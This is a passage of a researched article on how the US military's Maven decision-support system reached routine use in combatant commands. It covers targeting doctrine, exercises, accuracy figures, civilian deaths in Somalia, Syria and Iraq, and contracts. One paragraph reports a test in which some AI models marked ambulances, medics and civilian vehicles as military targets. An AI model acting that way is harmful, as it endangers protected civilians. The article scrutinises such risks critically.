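# AI decision-support systems in United States combatant commands: how they reached routine use and who oversees them

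## How a command approves a target, and what the software does

Artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support systems gather data and produce detections, rankings or recommendations, and a person then decides what to do with them. The United States military uses them to look for targets, match weapons to those targets and plan operations. Its main system is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, which runs on a platform made by the data-analytics company Palantir. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with algorithms for sorting through drone video. The combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations, now use Maven in live campaigns, including the air and missile campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

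Officers still decide what to strike. People disagree about whether those officers can properly check the software's output, and that depends a good deal on an approval procedure much older than Maven.

### The commands and their targeting staff

The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit, train and equip people, while the 11 combatant commands generally run wars. Each command is a headquarters whose commander directs units from all the services and answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President. Six cover a region: Africa Command, Central Command (the Middle East and nearby parts of Asia), European Command, Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command and Southern Command. The other five (Cyber, Space, Special Operations, Strategic and Transportation Command) each have a function or domain. For example, a destroyer in the Arabian Sea has a Navy crew and Navy maintenance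 but takes its operational orders from Central Command.

Several staffs within a command share the work of targeting. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, makes the intelligence directorate responsible for researching targets and maintaining the no-strike list, which names protected places such as schools and hospitals. The operations directorate manages the lists of targets that forces may attack. A civil affairs team advises on protecting civilians, and the staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law. Component commanders, who lead the air, land and sea forces in an operation, also nominate targets. A coordination board, usually chaired by the deputy commander, the operations director or a component commander, brings these people together.

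Much of the research on targets comes from organizations outside the command, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a command may assign that work to others but remains responsible for whether the result meets its commander's needs.

The Joint Chiefs have since replaced both documents. The procedure looks much the same, because the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still covers vetting, validation, collateral damage estimation and the commander's decision. The syllabus names these steps but doesn't give the rules for each, so details from 2018 may have changed.

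### One radar site, from nomination to damage report

Suppose an early-warning radar stands on a hill in a hostile country. Before anyone studies the site, the commander of the operation issues objectives (such as opening the country's airspace), sets priorities among types of target, and states who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf.

Every target then goes through **target development**. Analysts start with the air-defence system as a whole, including its radars, airfields, missile batteries and communications. They ask what this radar contributes, how soon the enemy would feel its loss, and how quickly they could repair it or switch to another. They open an electronic folder for the site, which fills up in three stages (basic, intermediate, advanced) with imagery, a description of what the site does, legal and planning notes, and finally an aimpoint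 that a certified analyst has measured in three dimensions. After the intermediate stage, the radar goes on a list of candidates.

Much of the information in the folder comes from a shared intelligence database, which in 2018 also held the no-strike lists. An out-of-date entry in the database can carry over into the folder and every later step. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a warning, printed in bold in the Joint Chiefs' target-development manual, that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

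**Vetting** is a check that the intelligence supporting a proposed target is accurate. For a proposed radar target, the intelligence agencies check whether it is a radar, whether it does what the target folder claims, and whether anyone other than the enemy's air force depends on it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies do it only if the commander asks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that run a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. They advise against vetting every target because routine requests would take up analysts needed for difficult cases. A lone military radar might therefore never be vetted, though one that also guides airliners probably should be. Even after vetting, the commander may strike the target regardless of the agencies' findings. The manual describes the next step as a check on "vetted" targets, as though all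 of them had been vetted, which leaves the status of an unvetted target less clear than it should be.

**Validation** determines whether striking the radar would serve the commander's aims and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fight) permit it. This step is required, and a validation board or similar body carries it out. The radar then goes on one of two lists, depending on whether restrictions apply to attacking it. A restriction might rule out a certain munition or require the command to consult another agency first. As the manual defines this step, the board checks the folder against the commander's guidance and the law but does not repeat the intelligence work, so it can apply the law correctly to incorrect facts.

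Weapons specialists then work out which munition, and how many, would put the radar out of action. For each option, they must include an estimate of civilian harm, which the military calls collateral damage estimation. Trained and certified staff normally produce it by a standard method. The commander must weigh the estimate against the military advantage expected from the strike, because the law forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to that advantage. If the estimate exceeds that theatre's limit for sensitive targets, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

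**Legal advice** comes throughout this process from the staff judge advocate, who reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces to them, but the commander makes the decision. A lawyer "must be immediately available" and commanders at every level "should" consult one, though the manual does not quite require a legal opinion on each target.

The commander must approve targets but may delegate this authority. Targets arrive for approval as a list. Components and staff sections submit nominations, and planners merge them in order of priority. Because the list may contain more targets than the available forces can hit, the planners draw a line where they expect resources to run out. Target specialists condense long folders into short briefs before the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list. "The commander approved the target" may therefore mean that the commander approved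 a list on which this radar was number 140, after a briefing on the plan as a whole.

A tasking order then assigns the strike to a unit, whose crews plan the mission in detail. Checks continue until the weapon leaves the aircraft. Staff confirm that the radar is still at the location recorded in the target folder and that hitting it still matters, and the force must positively identify it. If it becomes apparent that the site is no longer a lawful target, the attack must stop.

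**Damage assessment** ends one cycle and begins the next. The intelligence and operations staffs share the work. They first establish whether the weapon hit. Later they assess whether the radar can still function, how the munition performed, how civilians and their property were harmed, and whether to strike again. The manual treats damage assessment as a standing part of every operation.

When a target turns up during the current day's operations, such as a mobile launcher that has just left its shelter, the staff don't have time for the full process and use a shorter version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They still validate the target, but its folder is thinner, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, and they accept that fast-moving targets may go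 forward with less detail.

### The same radar on the Maven screen

Targeting staffs had plenty of software before Maven. According to the 2018 manual's appendix on that software, no single tool covered the whole process. People transferred information manually from one program to the next. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, demonstrated Maven in public in March 2026 and said that the work, which Maven puts on one screen, used to take eight or nine systems.

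Public information about that screen comes largely from people with a reason to show it at its best. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defence official called Stanley's demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out part of what the system does. The sequence of steps is nevertheless consistent across these accounts.

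Maven shows the user a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents with the positions of friendly forces and information on where civilians live. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise certain objects in images, search the incoming pictures and put a yellow box around anything that resembles one of those objects. A box labelled as a radar appears on our hill.

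An analyst looks at the picture and confirms or corrects the label. With a few clicks, the user then moves the detection into a queue of possible targets for staff to handle. The software compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and ranks them. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same interface, and afterwards watches the target through the same sensor feeds. Large language models, added later, let staff ask questions about all this data in ordinary English.

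Which of these outputs are the machine's and which are a person's is easy to lose track of when they share a screen:

| On the screen | Where it comes from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow box with the label "radar" | Computer-vision model | Detection |
| Confirmed or corrected label | Analyst | Human check on the detection |
| Entry in the target workflow | User | Decision to consider the object, with no approval to strike it |
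| Ranked aircraft and missiles | Algorithm | Recommendation |
| Chosen strike option | User | Decision |
| Strike order | Person with authority to give it | Decision |
| New imagery of the hill after the strike | Sensors, with or without a model's labels | Data or detection, for people to assess |

A detection is a claim that something is present, such as a radar at a particular location. A recommendation is a claim about what to do, such as which aircraft best suits the job. A decision commits someone to act. Each of the three can go wrong separately. If a model labels a water tank as a radar, even an excellent recommendation will send a suitable aircraft to the wrong object. The label may also be right but the ranking of aircraft poor, because fuel and distance are easy to calculate and the effect on a neighbouring village is not.

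The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a new detection an "emerging target" at most, meaning an object that deserves a closer look and may then be discarded or placed on the no-strike list. Reporting on Maven tends to blur the difference between a detection and a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists the system's three core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. "Generating targets" is too strong by the military's own definition, and the article adds that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

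The word "validation" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. CSIS uses it for an analyst's confirmation that the software has correctly labelled the object in the yellow box. In targeting doctrine, validation is the board's judgement that a strike would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. An analyst who clicks to confirm "radar" has not validated the target in that second sense. Nor has the analyst fully vetted it, which would also require asking what the site is for and who else uses it. An official who says that humans validate Maven's output could mean either kind of validation.

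The published descriptions of the screen also leave out several of the doctrinal steps. They go from detection to workflow to strike option to order, and mention no screen for the validation board, the estimate of civilian harm or the legal review. The public demonstrations don't show whether those steps happen elsewhere in Maven or outside it, though Palantir lists "target management" among Maven's capabilities.

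### Why a person can decide and still depend on the screen

Maven is decision-support software rather than a weapon in the usual sense. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) put decision-support systems and autonomous weapons in separate categories and argue that a criticism of one does not always apply to the other. Decision-support software, which militaries have used since the 1970s, turns intelligence into a picture of the situation, then generates and ranks courses of action. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and the Pentagon has a separate policy for such weapons, Directive 3000.09. When a command uses Maven, a person is always supposed to order the attack.

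That distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than people sometimes think. It shows that somebody gave an order, but not what that person knew, how long they looked, or whether they had any way to find out that the label was wrong.

Commanders relied on other people's summaries long before AI, but the software adds to that dependence in three ways. People look where the model has drawn boxes, so they may overlook an object it missed. The ranking determines which options they discuss. A merged map hides the differences between its sources, so a drone picture from this morning and a database entry from eight years ago can look equally current. For the radar on the hill, an overhead image can confirm that a low building still stands beside the mast, but it may well not show that the garrison has left and a clinic has moved in.

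In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a version of this problem, using weather forecasts as their example. When a program pulls in forecasts automatically, the person who receives them may not know the weaknesses of the data or whether any forecaster has reviewed it, and may then make a risky targeting decision based on wrong or expired information. In their appendix, the Joint Chiefs classed targeting automation as "decision support technology", encouraged commanders to automate where they can, and warned them against relying on automation for expertise.

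Maven's defenders reply that the old way of working left hardly any time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. These are one person's rough figures, but the complaint is familiar, and software that collects the data could give people more time to question it. A command may equally well use that time on more targets. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing and doesn't measure how often a label or recommendation was wrong.

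Wood and colleagues list several ways such systems can distort judgement, including the framing of the options and a bias towards acting. The one that comes up most in arguments about Maven is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or heeding, evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong output or to miss something because the machine did not flag it.

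Training is one of the few defences a command has against it. The Joint Targeting School's staff course lasts ten working days and includes an hour on the law of war, an hour on managing target lists (including vetting and validation), an hour on estimating collateral damage and, at the end, a seven-hour mock targeting board. Maven, AI and automation do not appear in any of the lesson titles or objectives. Soldiers learn the software in other classes, such as one in Arlington, Virginia, that DefenseScoop pictured in February 2026.

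## Exercises and early strikes, 2017 to 2024

Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps learned to use Maven by helping its developers build it. The corps is based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and deploys at short notice to crises abroad. In 2020, under General Michael Kurilla, it set out to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps" through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, MeriTalk (2024) reported. Much of what the public knows about Maven's performance before it reached every combatant command comes from those exercises. The rest comes from a few operations, including one in which AI's role became public only seven years later.

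### Scarlet Dragon and the 20-person cell

Scarlet Dragon began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, according to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), and the corps now holds it three times a year. In an early trial in summer 2020, an AI program scanned satellite pictures for possible targets, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers in the command post to confirm it. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This account comes from a Bloomberg article excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

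*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how the exercises ran. Its research team, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. In a Scarlet Dragon exercise, soldiers practise every step of a real strike. They look for possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out any they could not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. They start with simple simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

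The software companies worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so new features reached users within about three months. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Their engineers sat with the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what frustrated them. As the series grew, several combatant commands connected their own software and equipment to Maven in October 2021, and NATO members took part in 2023.

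Many soldiers doubted at first that AI could help the artillery. They came to accept it with experience, though not completely. When operators noticed that an algorithm's accuracy was slipping, they switched it off. On another occasion, a change in the weather degraded an algorithm's performance, and the soldiers worked with its developers to improve it. The soldiers were checking the software and catching its faults, but they used the same tool month after month, had its engineers in the room, and were looking for practice targets that somebody had already identified. A staff officer in a live campaign seldom finds out so quickly that a label was wrong.

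Probasco's often-quoted finding from Scarlet Dragon is that the corps, using Maven, showed it could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reputedly the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

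It is less clear what the corps matched. Probasco refers to the Iraq cell's "performance" without giving a measure such as targets per day or minutes per target. Army Times, in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, reported the finding as 20 soldiers managing the same workload. According to Probasco, Kurilla judged the project by how efficient targeting became. The comparison therefore seems to be of output per person. On that measure, the result is impressive and quite believable, because moving information between systems takes many people and software does it well. Even the head counts may not be comparable, since the 20 are the cell's members, without the companies' engineers, while the 2,000 who "benefitted" the Iraq cell could well include support staff.

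Output per person doesn't measure accuracy or civilian harm. Two cells can process the same number of targets while one is wrong twice as often. An exercise can hardly measure civilian harm because no civilians live near the practice targets. Decommissioned tanks used as targets also aren't hidden under trees, moved at night or placed near inflatable decoys, as an enemy's tanks might be. Probasco set out to explain how the Army got the system built and deliberately left out its technical details, so these gaps aren't faults in the study. They matter when people cite the 20-person result as evidence that Maven targets well.

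Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. In a cell of 20 people who did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Probasco described this rate in 2024 as a hope. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) describes it as an ability, citing a 2025 speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and produced Maven's computer-vision models. The system may have reached that rate by then. Neither account gives an error rate at that speed.

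### How often the labels were right

According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven's identifications were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

Maven's models draw boxes for an analyst to confirm, so the figure that matters most to a command is how often the analyst and the software together are right. The three percentages don't measure this, and they don't distinguish wrong labels from missed objects. An overall score of 60 per cent could mean that 40 of every 100 boxes carry the wrong label, which gives the analyst many boxes to reject but leaves the errors visible. It could also mean that 40 of every 100 real tanks get no box, in which case the analyst may never look at them.

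The drop in bad conditions is probably the more useful finding, because several accounts drawn from Manson's book describe similar drops. *Point, click, destroy*, a press review of the book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a rate of only 30 per cent in the Philippines. The people in the pictures looked much the same, but the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A detection model learns from labelled examples, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm, and it learns the background along with the object. Airwars reports that accuracy can also fall below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change how the land looks. An average from one theatre is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another, and a command would want a figure for its own terrain and season.

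By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to find possible Russian targets in Ukraine and passing their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Russian forces hid, and the models had trouble with snow, foliage, decoys and tanks with their turrets blown off. The daily totals don't show how many of the locations were correctly identified.

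Developers have had years to retrain and replace the models, and CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment. The newer public figures are about speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system went from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had large language models. Newer accuracy figures do not appear to be public, though the Pentagon may well have them, since a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, was responsible for testing the software continuously during the Scarlet Dragon years.

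Recent figures exist for other software. In late 2026 the research institute Vals AI asked 14 general-purpose AI models to pick out military targets, partly in simulated drone footage of eastern Ukraine. Some repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances and medics treating the wounded as targets, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report on the study. Vals AI cautions that its test does not measure accuracy in real combat. Maven's detection models also differ from general-purpose models because they are trained for this one job, so the results can't replace the missing figure.

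### Somalia before and after December 2017

Project Maven was deployed to a war zone well before Scarlet Dragon existed. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who approved the project, wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. That December, the team installed its first algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were helping to fight al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration work, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

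As Kraus retells it from Manson's book, the special operators found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it somewhat useful for detecting people and vehicles, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong. This version was much simpler than today's Maven. Its models drew boxes around what they detected in whatever program a unit already used to watch drone video, and it did not rank aircraft or have a button for ordering a strike.

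Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026 it published a study with The Intercept comparing what happened there in the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after. The study appeared as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and as Shabibi's article. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the numbers, which are divided to produce the last row of the table.

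| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars also recorded at least eight civilians injured in the first period.

The higher number of strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 19 fewer than they did. The average strike may therefore have become more dangerous to civilians, but the numbers are small. Only about nine of the 64 strikes in the first period, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and four more harmful strikes would have brought that share roughly level with the later one.

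Shortly before the algorithms arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more widely. The Intercept reports all of these changes and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. Any one of these changes could have led to more strikes, and the looser standard alone could have made each strike more dangerous. Some of the strikes counted as "before" the algorithms presumably also took place under the new rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

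The longer record also points towards policy as the main reason for the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in President Biden's four. Strikes fell by three quarters under Biden even though Project Maven was larger and better than it had been in 2018, so the software plainly did not dictate how many strikes took place. It may still have contributed. The Intercept notes that a tool meant to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. Such a tool may matter most when a president wants to use it.

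The starting date is also a problem. If the operators at Baledogle unplugged the first algorithms, the AI was not in use for some unknown part of the "after" period. Strikes from those months still count as strikes after the introduction of AI, even though AI may have played no part in them.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that harm rose after the software arrived and that any protection the software gave civilians was too weak to keep the total down. It can't show what the total would have been without the software. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that the Somali data give no evidence of AI reducing harm, is therefore the best supported. Separating the software's effect from that of the rules would require comparing strikes from the same months and under the same rules, some with Project Maven's detections and some without. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes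 used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Supporters of the project have no better data. An American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, in a strike that did not use Maven. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team argued that AI on drone feeds would have saved them, which is possible. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on the project complained to Manson that people always promise AI will save lives and "don't really specify how".

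Palantir answered the study's questions in general terms. A spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute the Somali figures. The Intercept's article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had already disagreed with Airwars for years about how many civilians its strikes killed. In 2018 it tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties there and judged two credible, according to an internal document obtained by The Intercept (2019). A year later the command still denied killing any civilians in one strike, despite what local sources had told Airwars, but it told The Intercept (2020) that it was reexamining several earlier cases because of Airwars' findings. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*,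 a running record of the campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths and lists five that American forces have confirmed. Five deaths would be too few to compare the periods before and after 2017, so the study depends on accepting Airwars' count over the military's.

The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 that Airwars' running record gives for the entire campaign. The running record includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting at least "fair". Either the study used a looser test or Airwars has revised its records since. A looser test applied to both periods would not necessarily invalidate the comparison, but it would make the absolute numbers less reliable than they look.

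### The car at Barisha

The Barisha strike is a single case, but unlike the Somali totals, it includes a specific detection followed by a known attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from a day's work at an olive press.

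Project Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. Shabibi bases this account on Manson's book, which in 2026 first revealed the software's role, and on what Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR soon after the raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

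The software correctly reported a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test. The detection resembles the one in the Somali raid, where an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes. If Barakat's account is true, the people who had seconds or minutes to judge who was in the vehicle and what they were doing there judged wrongly, and raising the software's accuracy from 60 to 84 per cent would not have helped the three men.

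The software still mattered, because without the detection the commander might not have known about the vehicle in time to attack it. A newly flagged vehicle near the compound also looks far more suspicious during a raid than it would on an ordinary evening. Public accounts don't describe what the commander saw on the screen, whether anyone mentioned that an algorithm had made the detection, or what other information supported the order. Those details would show whether the commander relied heavily on the software or treated it as one source among several.

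### More than 85 targets in one night

By early 2024 Kurilla had moved from the 18th Airborne Corps to lead Central Command, where he was championing Maven. On the night of 2 February, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan had killed three people, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command said the targets belonged to Iranian-backed forces and included command centres, rocket launchers and supply sites. The Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit its own security forces and civilian places. According to Airwars, the corps at Fort Bragg was responsible for the targeting, so the people who had rehearsed with Maven were by then using it in real strikes.

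Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find the targets. This appears to be the first time the American military had said so publicly about particular strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. The quote also appears in *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of an article from The Independent. Moore did not say how many of the 85 targets computer vision had first detected and how many were already in the command's files.

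One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away and died in the blast. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. According to local reports, the strikes killed up to three civilians. Up to five medical staff of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, a group of mostly Iranian-backed militias that Iraq has partly absorbed into the state, were also reported killed.

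When Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had played a part in al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

The two statements can both be true, but the second makes the first much weaker evidence that AI was not used. If nobody recorded which detections led to which strikes, investigators would find no indication of AI whether or not it had been used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that none of them examined the technology behind the choice of target. Central Command did not explain how its investigators had checked.

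AI may well have had no part in this death, or have found the car correctly before a later mistake. Al-Rawi seems to have been a bystander, and bystanders are supposed to be identified in the estimate of civilian harm and by whoever watches the target just before the weapon lands. A detection model can correctly identify a parked car without showing who is standing next to it. In January 2025 the Pentagon sent the family a letter of condolence, signed by the Air Force chief of staff, that did not mention how the strike came about.

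## From prototype contract to permanent programme

By the time the Army signed its first large contract for Maven in May 2024, Central Command had already struck targets that machine learning had helped to find. Maven's use continued to spread before formal arrangements were in place. Every combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March, in the second week of the campaign against Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by 30 September. A program of record is an approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget and a responsible office.

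### Contracts, ceilings and money spent

The May 2024 contract let the Army order up to $480 million of work from Palantir over five years. The official notice, reproduced in the contract database HigherGov, describes the purchase as the "Maven Smart System prototype" and records that the Army solicited and received one bid. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) calls the same award a production contract. The award was legally for a prototype, but "production" is closer to how the military used the software. Palantir executives said at the time that the contract would first cover Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Commands, all of which were running live operations.

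Later in 2024 Palantir won a second five-year contract, worth about $100 million, to give the services wider access to Maven, as GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* reported. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the first contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) said that combatant commands in particular were using Maven more to direct operations as they unfolded. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had just bought $28 million of access for its own analysts, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in ‘Year of AI,’ Whitworth Says* (2025).

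In July 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir, a single contract through which it can buy any of the company's software. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) puts its value at up to $10 billion over a decade. The agreement replaced 75 Palantir contracts and serves the whole Army, so only part of that money could go to Maven.

Most of these sums are ceilings on what the government may order. By June 2026 it had committed about $329 million under the contract with the $1.3 billion ceiling. When the Pentagon raised that ceiling, an Army official told DefenseScoop, "No acquisition decisions have been made." Press reports often omit this distinction. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) puts investment in the platform at $13 billion, a figure that seems to come from the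 Pentagon's entire 2026 budget for AI and autonomy, most of which was for drones.

### Who uses Maven, and for what

Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven, his agency's programme of image-detection models, in May 2025, more than twice as many as in January. They reached it through more than 35 software tools. News reports usually treat the figure as the number of people using Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, but fewer people may have been using that platform.

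James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave later figures at a conference in September 2026: about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by the time he spoke. He credited the Iran campaign with the increase (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If the counts are comparable, the number of users grew two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. The war may have kept demand high, but Maven was spreading at least as fast before it.

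Many of these people have nothing to do with choosing targets. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps, where about 5,500 people used Maven in one month of summer 2026, has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Until October 2026 only certain Marine units had licences, and only on the military's secret-level network. Now any Marine command, including the reserves, can open accounts on every network its people may use. The new licences took effect before the Corps had released its updated implementation plan. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps said the plan would follow and told commands to name someone to lead the work.

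Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, wanted Maven for sharing information with other commands. In August 2024 its commander, General Gregory Guillot, said this information included live data on threats, targets and logistics, and that he hoped to "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands". Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* illustrates why that might matter with a joint flight by Chinese and Russian bombers two weeks earlier near Alaska, where an aircraft can quickly pass from one command's area to another's. In 2026 the command described its use of Maven as "AI-enabled command-and-control" for homeland defence.

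Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies for the other commands, says Maven is one of several tools it uses to speed up decisions and stay connected while supporting many operations at once. Neither command explains in its statement what Maven recommends to its staff or how they check those recommendations.

DefenseScoop spent several weeks in spring 2026 asking all 11 combatant commands whether the change to a program of record might disrupt their work. Northern Command expected no disruption, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Special Operations Command and Space Command confirmed that they had received Feinberg's memo but wouldn't discuss it. Indo-Pacific Command offered no comment, and Southern Command said it did not comment on internal memos. Central, European, Africa, Strategic and Cyber Commands and Palantir referred the reporters to the Pentagon, which declined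 to comment, citing operational security.

Some details of how commands use Maven need protecting, but a former senior defence official pointed out that the Pentagon was then posting videos of its strikes on Iran every day. Southern Command, which has led the strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, disclosed more in its budget papers than through its spokesperson. In those papers, it asked Congress for an extra $3 million for Maven to "support increased mission sets", according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern Command Seeks to Boost Use of Palantir’s Maven System* (2026).

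### No agreed measure of progress

Maven is the central part of a much larger effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It is meant to connect the sensors, weapons and headquarters of all the services, and of some allies, so that a commander can use data from any of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands about this effort and published its findings in April 2025, a month before the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Maven's contract.

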